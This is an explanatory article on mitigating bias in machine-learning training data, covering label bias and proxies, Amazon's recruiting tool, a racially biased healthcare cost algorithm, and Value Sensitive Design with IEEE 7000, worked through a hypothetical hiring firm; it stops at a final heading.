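# Mitigating Bias in Training Data: Techniques, Their Limits and the Use of Value Sensitive Design

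## How skewed training data make a system unfair

Bias in training data is a skew in the past cases from which a computer model learns to make predictions. Employers use such models to rank job applicants, banks to decide who gets a loan, and hospitals to pick out patients who need extra care. A model that learns from skewed cases tends to repeat the skew, so people whom earlier decision-makers treated badly can be denied the job, loan or care again. Bias mitigation tries to prevent this. Much of the work is statistical, but the hardest part is judging whether the past decisions were good, because the data seldom record that.

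### How a model learns from past cases

Suppose, for example, that a firm has the files of 1,000 past job applicants. Each file lists facts about the applicant, called features, such as degrees, former employers and years of experience. It also records a recruiter's verdict, "suitable" or "unsuitable", which is called the label. The firm wants a model that predicts the label of a new application.

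In the simplest kind of model, every feature has a weight, a number that raises or lowers the applicant's score. The learning procedure starts with arbitrary weights, scores all the past applicants and compares the scores with the labels. It then shifts the weights a little to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until further shifts bring no improvement. A cut-off turns each score into a prediction. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe the goal as predicting a "true outcome" from features. But the firm's only labels are the recruiter's marks, and no step in the procedure checks whether the recruiter was right.

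Of the 1,000 applicants, 600 are men and 400 are women. Sex, like race or age, is a protected attribute, meaning that unfair treatment based on it is a legal or moral concern.

| | Marked suitable | Marked unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Women | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| All | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. Going by the recruiters' marks, the base rate is 50% for men and 25% for women, so a model that learns these marks well will pass men about twice as often as women.

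An evaluator judges a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers and tallying four kinds of case in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Model predicts "suitable" | Model predicts "unsuitable" |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is suitable | True positive | False negative |
| Applicant is unsuitable | False positive | True negative |

When a model screens job applicants, its true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom it passes, and its false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it passes. Rejecting a suitable applicant (a false negative) deprives that person of the chance of a job, while passing an unsuitable one (a false positive) wastes the employer's time. Hardt and colleagues compute both rates separately for each group. If a model passes 270 of 300 suitable men but only 80 of 100 suitable women, the true positive rate is 90% for men and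 80% for women. Computing these rates requires knowing who is suitable, but the evaluator usually has nothing better to go on than the recruiters' marks.

### When a skew counts as bias

*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes a definition of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 1996. (Friedman was also a founder of Value Sensitive Design, a method for building human values into technology.) Under this definition, a computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others, by denying them a good or giving them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Unequal pass rates alone are therefore not enough to make a system biased. A program that loses applications at random is faulty but not biased, because it does not single anyone out. A program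 that rejects all applicants for surgeon jobs who lack a medical degree is systematic, but it is not biased either, because its grounds are reasonable.

Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias into three types by its source. Preexisting bias exists before the system does and comes from society or from the attitudes of individuals who shape the system. A recruiter who habitually marks women down, for example, produces training labels that contain the same bias. Technical bias arises from the limits of the tools, or from forcing human matters into a form that a computer can handle. If a program counts experience only as unbroken years of employment, a parent who took two years off will score as a beginner. Emergent bias appears in use, after the design is complete, when social values change or the users differ from those the designers had in mind. A firm that builds a screening model around one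 country's universities and then opens an office abroad will get unreliable assessments of applicants there.

Simon and colleagues report the criticism that research on fair machine learning focuses on preexisting bias and neglects the other two kinds. This matters to anyone repairing training data, because a firm could correct every label and still use the program that counts only unbroken years.

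*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) studies three faults in training data. Underrepresentation means that a group has a smaller share of the training data than of the population the system will serve. Women are 40% of the firm's files, so if half of next year's applicants are women, the files underrepresent them. Label bias means that the labels are systematically wrong to the disadvantage of one group. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of arrest records. Police focus more on poorer neighbourhoods, which skews American crime data against Black citizens. A proxy is a feature that indirectly reveals a protected attribute. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works in the lending industry, lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples, and adds that several features that are harmless individually can reveal the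 attribute in combination.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of such a failure is Amazon's recruiting tool. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. Amazon had received these CVs over ten years, mostly from men.

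By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants shared, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because of the bias and because the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

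Underrepresentation alone may not explain the case, although people often cite it as an example of that problem. If the few women who applied had succeeded as often as the men, training a model on applicants' success would not have led it to mark down the word "women's". The penalty would make sense if the label was past hiring and recruiters had hired women less often, which is how Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) understand it in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*. It could also have arisen if the models merely selected CVs that resembled those already on file. Dastin does not report which label the team used, so it is impossible to say with confidence how much each cause contributed.

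### Why deleting the sex field does not cure the model

Hardt and colleagues argue that removing the protected attribute from the data, which they call "fairness through unawareness", is ineffective because a model can infer the attribute from other features. Amazon's models were unfair even though, according to Parasurama and Sedoc, they never had the candidate's sex as an explicit input.

Suppose that 80 of the 400 women in the firm's 1,000 files mention a women's club or college, that no man does, and that these 80 are typical of the women. Recruiters marked a quarter of the women suitable, so they marked about 20 of these 80. That leaves 380 favourable marks among the other 920 applicants, or 41%. Even if the firm deletes the sex field, applicants whose files contain the word "women's" still have only a 25% chance of a favourable label. Unless other features account for the difference,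 a model can match the labels more closely by giving the word a negative weight. The word doesn't identify the other 320 women, so on average it looks like a weak proxy for sex. Sharma argues that this average is misleading, because one revealing value is enough for a model to treat a subgroup differently.

A model can still often infer an applicant's sex from a CV after the telltale words are deleted. Parasurama and Sedoc tested this with 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms. They first matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women of similar experience, education and skills, so that occupation alone would not separate the sexes. Then they trained models to predict the applicant's sex and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A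 simple model based on word counts scored 0.85 on the full text, 0.78 without names and contact details, and 0.75 when gendered words such as "waitress" and all hobbies were also removed. BigBird, a language model that also picks up context and style, scored 0.82 on the same stripped text.

Parasurama and Sedoc then blanked out the terms that BigBird had relied on most. Removing 10,000 of them left the score at 0.72, and removing 40,000 lowered it to 0.54. Once the score fell to around 0.7, a second model that predicted which applicants would get a callback began to lose accuracy, because the deletions were removing information about the job. These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers did not retrain the guessing model on the edited CVs, and a retrained model might have used clues that the original had not.

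Some employers now screen CVs with general-purpose language models, which respond to the same cues even though they were not trained on the employer's own files. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave models male and female versions of identical work histories, with names and pronouns left in. The average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) left the names out. They generated 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models inferred gender almost perfectly, mostly from the activities and hobbies. When 18 models scored the CVs one at a time, the male versions ranked higher in all four ethnic groups. When the models compared CVs in pairs, Indian and Malay women ranked above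 the men of their group. Tan and colleagues chose stereotyped hobbies on purpose, so their results show how models react to strong clues but do not estimate discrimination in real hiring.

Deleting a field works when nothing else in the data carries the same information. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study with Japanese candidate names, women scored 0.139 points higher than men, and hiding the names removed 0.135 points of that gap. But hiding the names also made the male and female versions identical, so the gap had to disappear. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) reports a similar result from a less artificial test, a recruitment simulation in which removing the discriminating field helped as long as the remaining variables were not too closely correlated with it. In real data they often are. Ceccon and colleagues trained models to predict a protected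 attribute from all the other variables, and across eight dataset-attribute pairs the scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.998, on the same scale as AUROC.

### One table, two readings

None of this shows whether the firm's recruiters were right about the 400 women. In reading A they were right, and 100 of the women were suitable. In reading B 200 were suitable, and the recruiters turned down half of them. The men's labels are right in both readings. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models reading B formally, with a biased hiring manager who labels some suitable candidates as unsuitable but never does the reverse.

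Imagine a model that reproduces the recruiters' marks exactly. Its confusion matrix for the 400 women depends on which reading is true.

| | Reading A: labels right | Reading B: half the suitable women turned down |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 100 | 100 |
| False negatives | 0 | 100 |
| False positives | 0 | 0 |
| True negatives | 300 | 200 |

In reading B, the model finds every suitable man but only half of the suitable women. An evaluator who tests it against the recruiters' marks will not notice this difference, because the model scores 100% on that test in either reading.

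A trained model can even do worse than the recruiters did. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between the 200 suitable women in reading B, but can use proxies to distinguish them from the men. It must then give all 200 the same prediction, and the prediction that best fits the data is the label most of them have. With 100 accepted and 100 rejected, both predictions fit equally well. If the recruiters had rejected 101, the best fit would be to reject all 200.

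Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, treat label bias as a chance, depending only on a person's group and true label, that the record shows the opposite of the truth. When the errors run in one direction only, the arithmetic is short:

recorded base rate = true base rate × (1 − share of suitable people turned down)

Reading A gives 25% × 1 = 25%, and Reading B gives 50% × 0.5 = 25%. A true rate of 40% with three-eighths of the suitable women turned down also gives 25%, as do many other combinations. Nobody can tell from the table which combination is true, and another thousand files from the same recruiters would not help.

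Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that choosing between the two readings requires an assumption. An employer cares about qualities such as knowledge of the job, but can observe only stand-ins for them, such as years of experience. One assumption is that the stand-ins closely match those qualities, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get" and which fits reading A. Another is that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have similar abilities and the measurement creates the difference between them. This fits reading B, where half the men and half the women are suitable. The firm could also look for evidence outside the table, for instance by having assessors who do not know the applicants' sex reassess some of the women it rejected.

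The firm needs grounds of this kind before it changes the data, because the remedy for one reading does damage under the other. If the labels are right, changing 100 of the women's marks to "suitable" adds 100 errors. If the recruiters turned down half the suitable women, leaving the marks alone trains the model to do the same. Even if the firm knew that reading B was true, it would not know which marks to change. Favier and colleagues stress that undoing label bias means correcting the right people's labels, which is harder than evening out the totals. If the firm changed the marks of 100 of the 300 rejected women at random, on average 33 of them would be suitable and 67 would not. The women's recorded base rate would then match the men's 50%, but 67 suitable women would still be marked as unsuitable.

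## Identifying the people affected and their values before building

The firm with the 1,000 files could ask assessors to look again at the women its recruiters rejected. But they would first need to know what "suitable" means, and a recruiter, an applicant and the head of the team with the vacancy may define it differently. Value Sensitive Design (VSD) is a method for settling such questions before anyone trains a model. It produces written decisions about what the model is for and whom it must not harm. These decisions don't correct the data, but the firm can check later corrections against them.

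Batya Friedman began developing VSD in the 1990s, in research on how people interact with computers. The psychologist Peter Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning worked on it with her. Helen Nissenbaum, who also wrote with Friedman about computer bias, joined her in an early study of web browser security. Friedman and David Hendry gave a full account of VSD in their 2019 book, *Value Sensitive Design: Shaping Technology with Moral Imagination*.

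*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) points out that people can find the wrong things important. Some want to treat another sex or race differently, but that doesn't make discrimination valuable. If a recruiter says in an interview that men fit the team better, the firm should record this as a risk, not as a value to design for.

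### Three kinds of investigation

A VSD project combines three kinds of investigation. The conceptual investigation is desk work. The designers use the proposed system, the law and philosophical writing on the relevant values to list the people the system will affect, briefly define the values at stake and make a first guess at the conflicts. In the empirical investigation, they interview, survey or observe those people, which usually changes the list. In the technical investigation, they examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or build a new one that supports it. At the firm, this would include checking what the application form records and leaves out.

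Designers can do these in any order and should expect to repeat them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for human rights in AI*, give the example of a prototype that reveals an unnoticed conflict, so the designers have to revisit their definitions. Designers may need to repeat the work even when everyone agrees on the values. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) warns that a technology may support a value in theory and fail to uphold it in use. For instance, everyone at the firm might agree to give credit for all relevant experience, then discover only in a trial that the form accepts nothing but unbroken years of employment.

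### Listing the stakeholders

VSD distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but feel its effects. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list as many indirect groups as they can, then prioritize groups that the system affects strongly, especially if a moral issue is involved, and large groups that it affects somewhat. Designers should record why they included or left out each group.

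| Group | Connection with the model | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Use its scores | Time, and control over their own judgement |
| Applicants | Fill in the form, never see the score | A chance of the job, privacy |
| Rejected applicants | Receive its decision, usually without reasons | Income, and the chance to correct a mistake |
| The 1,000 past applicants | Supplied the training data | Control over the use of their files |
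| People deterred from applying | None | A job they never tried for |
| The team with the vacancy | Works with whoever gets the job | A competent colleague |

Applicants are a borderline case because they use the application form but not the model. Friedman and colleagues recommend working through such cases. A firm that asked only who uses the model would list the recruiters and leave out the applicants.

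The people deterred from applying are the hardest to find, since they have no file. He, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, propose measuring "input fairness", which means examining who is in the applicant pool before looking at what the model does with it. Suppose half of the qualified people in the area are women. If they had applied at the same rate as men, the firm would have received 600 applications from women instead of 400, so 200 are missing. Some of these women may not have wanted the job. Others may have given up on a form that did not list their university, a problem that job seekers described in the posts He and colleagues studied. Correcting labels would not help these 200 women, so the firm would have to look for them through abandoned applications, job centres or professional associations.

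A hiring system affects almost everybody a little, so the list of people affected has no natural end. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) argues that VSD defines a stakeholder so broadly that the owners of for-profit prisons would get a place in a design process. In practice the researcher decides who counts, and outsiders can judge that choice only if the researcher writes down the reasons.

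### Finding out what people value

Before the interviews, the designers write a working definition of each value in a few sentences at most. The firm might write, "An applicant gets a fair hearing if we judge her on evidence that bears on the job, let her explain anything unusual in her file, and correct our mistakes when she points them out." This definition is specific enough for an interviewer to ask about each part, unlike "We value fairness."

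A value scenario is a short story that designers write about a system in wide, long-term use to bring out effects that a list of features would miss. Friedman and colleagues reprint one from a project on phone apps for parents. A father secretly installs a tracker on his son's phone and finds that he is also learning a lot about the son's best friend, who never agreed to this. When the son discovers the tracker, he stops trusting his father. A scenario for the firm might describe forty employers that have used the same screening model for five years. A woman who took two years off to care for a parent applies to all forty, and all forty reject her for the same reason, which nobody tells her. A single prejudiced recruiter could not have shut her out of all forty jobs.

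Friedman and colleagues suggest asking interviewees about a concrete case, because people often cannot explain directly how they think about privacy or trust. A typical question is whether it is "all right or not all right" for a system to do a certain thing, followed by "Why?" For example, an interviewer might ask a job applicant whether a program may reject an application that no person has read. She might say no, because she couldn't explain that illness caused the gap in her career. If asked why that matters, she might say that she is well now and can do the work. Her first answer is about being able to explain herself and her second is about relevance to the job, so the firm needs a different measure for each.

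People answer these questions less freely when the person asking has power over their future. Friedman and colleagues warn about such differences in power, using low-level employees as an example, and applicants are in a similar position. The firm would do better to use an outside interviewer and to include people who no longer have an application pending among those interviewed.

A ready-made list of values can also distort an analysis. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes students who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a standard list of values named privacy as the main issue. Others, who hadn't read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, found that the customers cared most about getting help quickly. The first group missed this, but the comparison doesn't show how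 much of the difference came from the list and how much from not visiting the shop.

The study by He and colleagues is a useful starting point for hiring. They collected 216,441 posts from r/jobs, a Reddit forum for job seekers, and trained a text classifier that marked 28,567 of them as about fairness in hiring. They then coded 870 posts by hand, stopping when further posts raised no new concerns. Job seekers complained about bias over sex, race and age, but also over appearance, family, location, career gaps, weak references and even the layout of a CV. Because the writers were mostly guessing why they had failed, the posts are poor evidence of how employers decide, but they are better evidence of what job seekers mind. Forum users may still differ from the firm's applicants. The firm could take its interview questions from this material but would still have to do the interviews.

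Designers can narrow down several design options with a method called value dams and flows. They drop any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (a dam) and favour options that many find appealing (a flow). Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam at about 7% to 10% of stakeholders, and say the right figure is an open question.

Suppose the firm asks 100 people about its options. Thirty-five strongly object to rejection with no chance of human review, so the firm drops that option. Seventy like a box in which applicants can explain something unusual, so the firm adds one. Only five object to timed video answers, which is below the limit. But if those five are the only respondents with a speech impairment, that whole group has objected, which the overall count doesn't show. The firm should therefore also count objections within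 each group.

### From a value to a requirement

A programmer cannot implement a value such as "a fair hearing" directly. In Van de Poel's values hierarchy, designers first translate the value into norms, which state what respecting it means in this setting, and then translate the norms into requirements that somebody can check. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports his example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is enough living space, and the requirement is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen.

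Designers first have to choose what a value means. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app that has to protect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app needs settings that let users decide who sees which data.

| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fair hearing | Judge applicants on evidence that bears on the job | Use no field that the firm cannot link to a task in the job description |
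| Fair hearing | Let applicants explain | Before rejecting anyone who fills in the explanation box, have a person read the file |
| Fair hearing | Correct mistakes | Have someone new answer each complaint within ten working days |

Each row of the table can be read from right to left, with the words "for the sake of" linking its entries. For example, a person reads the file for the sake of letting applicants explain. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that these links aren't logical deductions. Someone may accept the value and reject the norm, and the table helps the two sides find exactly where they disagree. The firm can also start with an existing practice on the right. If it asks why it counts unbroken years of work, and the answer is "experience", it may notice that people with gaps in their work history have experience too.

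### Accuracy against a fair hearing

A value tension is a conflict between values, or between stakeholders over one value. At the firm, the employer wants an accurate model that saves reading time, while applicants want a fair hearing, which takes time. Van de Poel lists four ways to handle a conflict between values. Designers can score both values on one scale and choose the design with the best total, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict.

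Defining accuracy differently removes part of the problem. If accuracy means correctly identifying people who can do the job, rather than agreeing with the recruiters' marks, a model that copies the marks is only 90% accurate in reading B, because it rejects 100 suitable women. Those women are denied fair consideration and the employer loses 100 capable candidates, so both have an interest in avoiding these rejections.

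The employer and the applicants still disagree about how much time to spend reading files. If each file takes six minutes, reading all 1,000 takes 100 hours. If the model passes 400 applicants, reading the other 600 files takes 60 hours. To meet each side's minimum needs, the firm could cap this reading at 30 hours and guarantee a human reader to every applicant who explains something. If 120 of the 600 use the box to do so, reading their files takes 12 hours. Reading a random 100 of the remaining 480 takes another 10 hours, for a total of 22, and lets the firm estimate how many suitable applicants the model rejects among those who don't use the box. He et al. also propose letting applicants explain unusual records, but caution that some people may exploit the opportunity.

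A new design can sometimes remove a conflict between values. In the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, Van de Poel gives the example of the Oosterschelde, a Dutch sea inlet that the authorities had planned to close with a dam. The dam would have protected the land from floods but destroyed the saltwater habitat, so engineers instead built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The firm's arrangement doesn't remove the conflict in this way, since 380 people still get a rejection that nobody has read.

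The employer also chose the 30-hour limit. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect what the powerful will accept while neglecting everyone else. The firm should show the arrangement to past applicants, including some it rejected, before treating it as settled.

### Four decisions in writing

With this material the firm can write down four decisions, each with its reason.

The model will predict whether two assessors, using written criteria and not knowing the applicant's sex, would judge the applicant able to do the job. The firm chose this target over the recruiter's mark because of the norm about relevant evidence. He and colleagues similarly advise preferring skills that the job needs over resemblance to earlier hires. The firm must now obtain new labels for this target.

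The firm will compare results for women and men, for people with and without career gaps, and for holders of foreign and domestic degrees. It will also compare the applicant pool with the qualified population. The comparison of women and men came from the files, and the others came from the interviews and forum posts. The firm cannot keep adding comparisons indefinitely, because rates for very small groups are unreliable. If 40 of the women have foreign degrees and 10 of those are suitable, the result for one suitable applicant changes that group's true positive rate by ten percentage points.

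The firm decides that rejecting a suitable applicant is five times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one. If an applicant's chance of being suitable is *p*, rejecting her has an expected loss of 5*p* and interviewing her has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Interviewing is better when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the cut-off is one-sixth, or about 17%. But the rule works only if the estimates of *p* are right. If the recruiters turned down half of the suitable women, as in reading B, regardless of what else was in their files, a model trained on the recruiters' marks will give a woman whose true chance is 20% an estimate of 10%, and the rule will reject her.

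The last decision is whether to build the model at all. A values hierarchy doesn't by itself lead designers to ask this. When someone at van de Poel's lecture asked whether designers who care about hens should refuse to design battery cages, he agreed that the question mattered but said his approach did not cover it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that if no available design meets an important norm, designers should consider that introducing AI would be harmful, and the hierarchy shows which value would suffer.

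The firm might write that it will stop if it can't spare the 22 hours, or if the two assessors disagree on more than 20 of 100 files, since a model would then have no stable answer to learn. It should write this early. Spiekermann and Winkler report that, in a case study of a telemedicine company, managers were less willing to change course because they had already fixed the purpose of the business.

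### IEEE 7000

Friedman and colleagues say that no simple checklist can guide VSD. Spiekermann and Winkler regard this freedom as a weakness, because companies want a repeatable, traceable process. IEEE, a professional organisation for engineers, tried to provide one. Its working group started in 2016. StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7000 model process addressing ethical concerns during system design*, an early project description, lists VSD among the expected components. IEEE (2021) launched the result as IEEE 7000, which became an international standard in 2022.

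A specialist called a Value Lead guides the work. The project team and stakeholder representatives imagine the system in use at scale and answer three questions: what benefits and harms would follow, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which of their own principles the team members see at risk. They group the answers under core values, which the organisation's leaders and the stakeholder representatives rank. The team then turns each value into requirements, with measurable thresholds where possible, asks what could prevent each requirement from being met, and adds a safeguard. A document called the Value Register records each step.

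The firm's entry might list a fair hearing as the value and require a person to read every explained file. The threat is that busy recruiters will skip the reading. As a safeguard, the software could block a rejection until the reader has entered a reason.

The standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), so a firm could follow every step and still not know which measure of fairness to calculate.

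### What the work costs, and how to recognise a paper exercise

Interviews produce a lot of material. In three case studies that Spiekermann and Winkler cite, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average, and students who examined a telemedicine start-up found 54 possible harms to values and 63 possible benefits. In the four projects that Friedman and colleagues list, the VSD researchers' guides for sorting such answers were 10 to 61 pages long. The work can also disrupt existing plans. The technical head of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the IEEE process changed 80% to 85% of how you design a system, and said he would use it again.

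Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the process detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. That figure covers harms people thought of, not harms a finished product avoided. Spiekermann was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

This work would take the firm roughly 350 hours. Thirty interviews at five hours each, including transcription and analysis, take 150 hours, and two assessors who each reread all 1,000 files at six minutes a file need another 200. The model saves 78 hours for every 1,000 applicants, because people read for 22 hours instead of 100. The firm therefore recovers this time only during the fifth round of 1,000 applicants, even if building the model takes no time. An employer that expects only one or two such rounds should have people read all the applications instead.

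Listing the people affected and their likely values at a desk is a legitimate way to begin, but the expense of the full process may tempt a firm to stop there. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers listed direct and indirect parties and their likely values to prepare interview questions, and said plainly that the list was not empirical data. The exercise becomes a formality when a firm presents such a list as its findings.

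An outsider can recognise this from the documents. The values match a published list word for word, and nobody can say when the interviews took place or whom the firm decided to leave out. The requirements include "treat applicants fairly" but no threshold that the model could fail to meet. Above all, the design is the same as before the consultation. A reviewer with time for only one question could ask what the firm had planned to do but gave up because of what an applicant said.

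## Choosing what to predict and recording where the data came from

The firm's first written decision was to predict the judgement of two assessors instead of the recruiter's mark. This choice of label can matter more than the shortage of women in the files. In reading B, where half of the women are suitable, adding more files from the same recruiters would leave the women's recorded base rate at about 25%. If the firm instead kept only 100 of the women's files, picked at random, and labelled them correctly, the rate would probably be between 40% and 60%.

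Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on seven datasets. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Removing group members led to less discrimination than research usually assumes, while wrong labels combined with proxies did far more harm. The experiments treat the datasets' original labels as correct, though nobody can guarantee that they are.

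Leaving people out of the data can still cause harm. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for healthcare organisations, gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that the skin absorbs. The devices measure the right thing but perform poorly on Black patients, probably because the developers relied mainly on White ones. In their work with dozens of organisations, however, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues more often found algorithms that predicted the wrong thing, which they call label choice bias.

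### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The best-documented case comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to identify candidates. By industry estimates, such software screens about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind.

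The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom they classed as White. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider their patients above the 55th. The researchers could see both the algorithm's inputs and its label, which outsiders rarely can with commercial software. The inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, without the patient's race. The label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

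The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

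Both findings can hold because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other possible explanations, such as problems with transport, work or childcare, distrust of doctors, and unequal treatment by doctors. A patient who needs care but doesn't get it has low costs, so a model that predicts costs accurately will give that patient a low score.

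To measure the disparity, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation uses illnesses that doctors recorded after the algorithm made its prediction, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

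The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same patients, features and learning procedure each time and changing only the label. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
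| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubled between the first row and the last, although the sample was the same. The patients in the last row account for a smaller part of the hospital's spending, so anyone who thinks the programme exists to save money could defend the first row. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable on that ground, but they argue that such programmes don't reduce costs overall and mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital. That purpose would favour one of the other two labels. A statistician can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the programme is for.

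Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. This result is relevant to employers that rely on recruiters to catch a model's mistakes.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

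These figures use an imperfect measure of health. A chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this in their playbook and recommend checking several measures, though even a blood pressure reading exists only for patients who came in for care. If Black patients' conditions go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is larger than the study found.

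An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the cost predictions matched the recorded labels. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute blames the habit of treating accuracy as a match between the two. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the stronger criticism that cost would also have passed a conventional check of whether it was a valid measure, because it is reliable and easy to record. Obermeyer discussed the healthcare industry's progress since the study in KFF's June 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

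### How to choose a label

The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues turns this experience into a procedure that other organisations can adapt. The team first identifies the decision that the model will inform, then writes down what an ideal model would tell the decision-maker before looking up which recorded variable the existing model predicts. That variable can be hard to find. In the playbook's worked example, the head of the team that uses a "risk engine" answers that it predicts risk, and the fact that it predicts costs appears only in the developer's promotional material.

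Next, the team lists every recorded outcome that might serve as the prediction target and asks who recorded it and why. A clinic may want to predict which patients will skip an appointment by choice, but its records don't distinguish them from patients who had no way of getting there. A team that wants to predict the onset of heart failure will find a billing code, but whether a patient has that code depends partly on the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance. Employers face the same problem. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that had set a minimum height and weight for its recruits. The job required strength, but the prison system used height and weight as stand-ins instead of testing for it, and these minimums excluded women.

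For each candidate outcome, the team then sorts people by the existing model's score and plots the average outcome at each score level, with a separate line for each group. If the lines diverge, people from different groups with the same score differ, on average, in that outcome. Statistical tools can help with this comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one that the researchers tried on the three health labels with a sample of 1,024 patients.

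The label with the smallest gap between groups isn't necessarily the best. A firm could label applicants by whether they spelled its name correctly and find no difference between men and women, but the label would be useless. Comparing labels shows where to ask questions, and people who know the work have to answer them. When Obermeyer and colleagues studied how a hospital ranked emergency patients by urgency, they asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. Data scientists and doctors then translated the list into diagnoses and test results that the hospital already recorded. For a health plan, a committee that included patients wrote the rules for buying and using algorithms.

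### The recruiters' marks and their rivals
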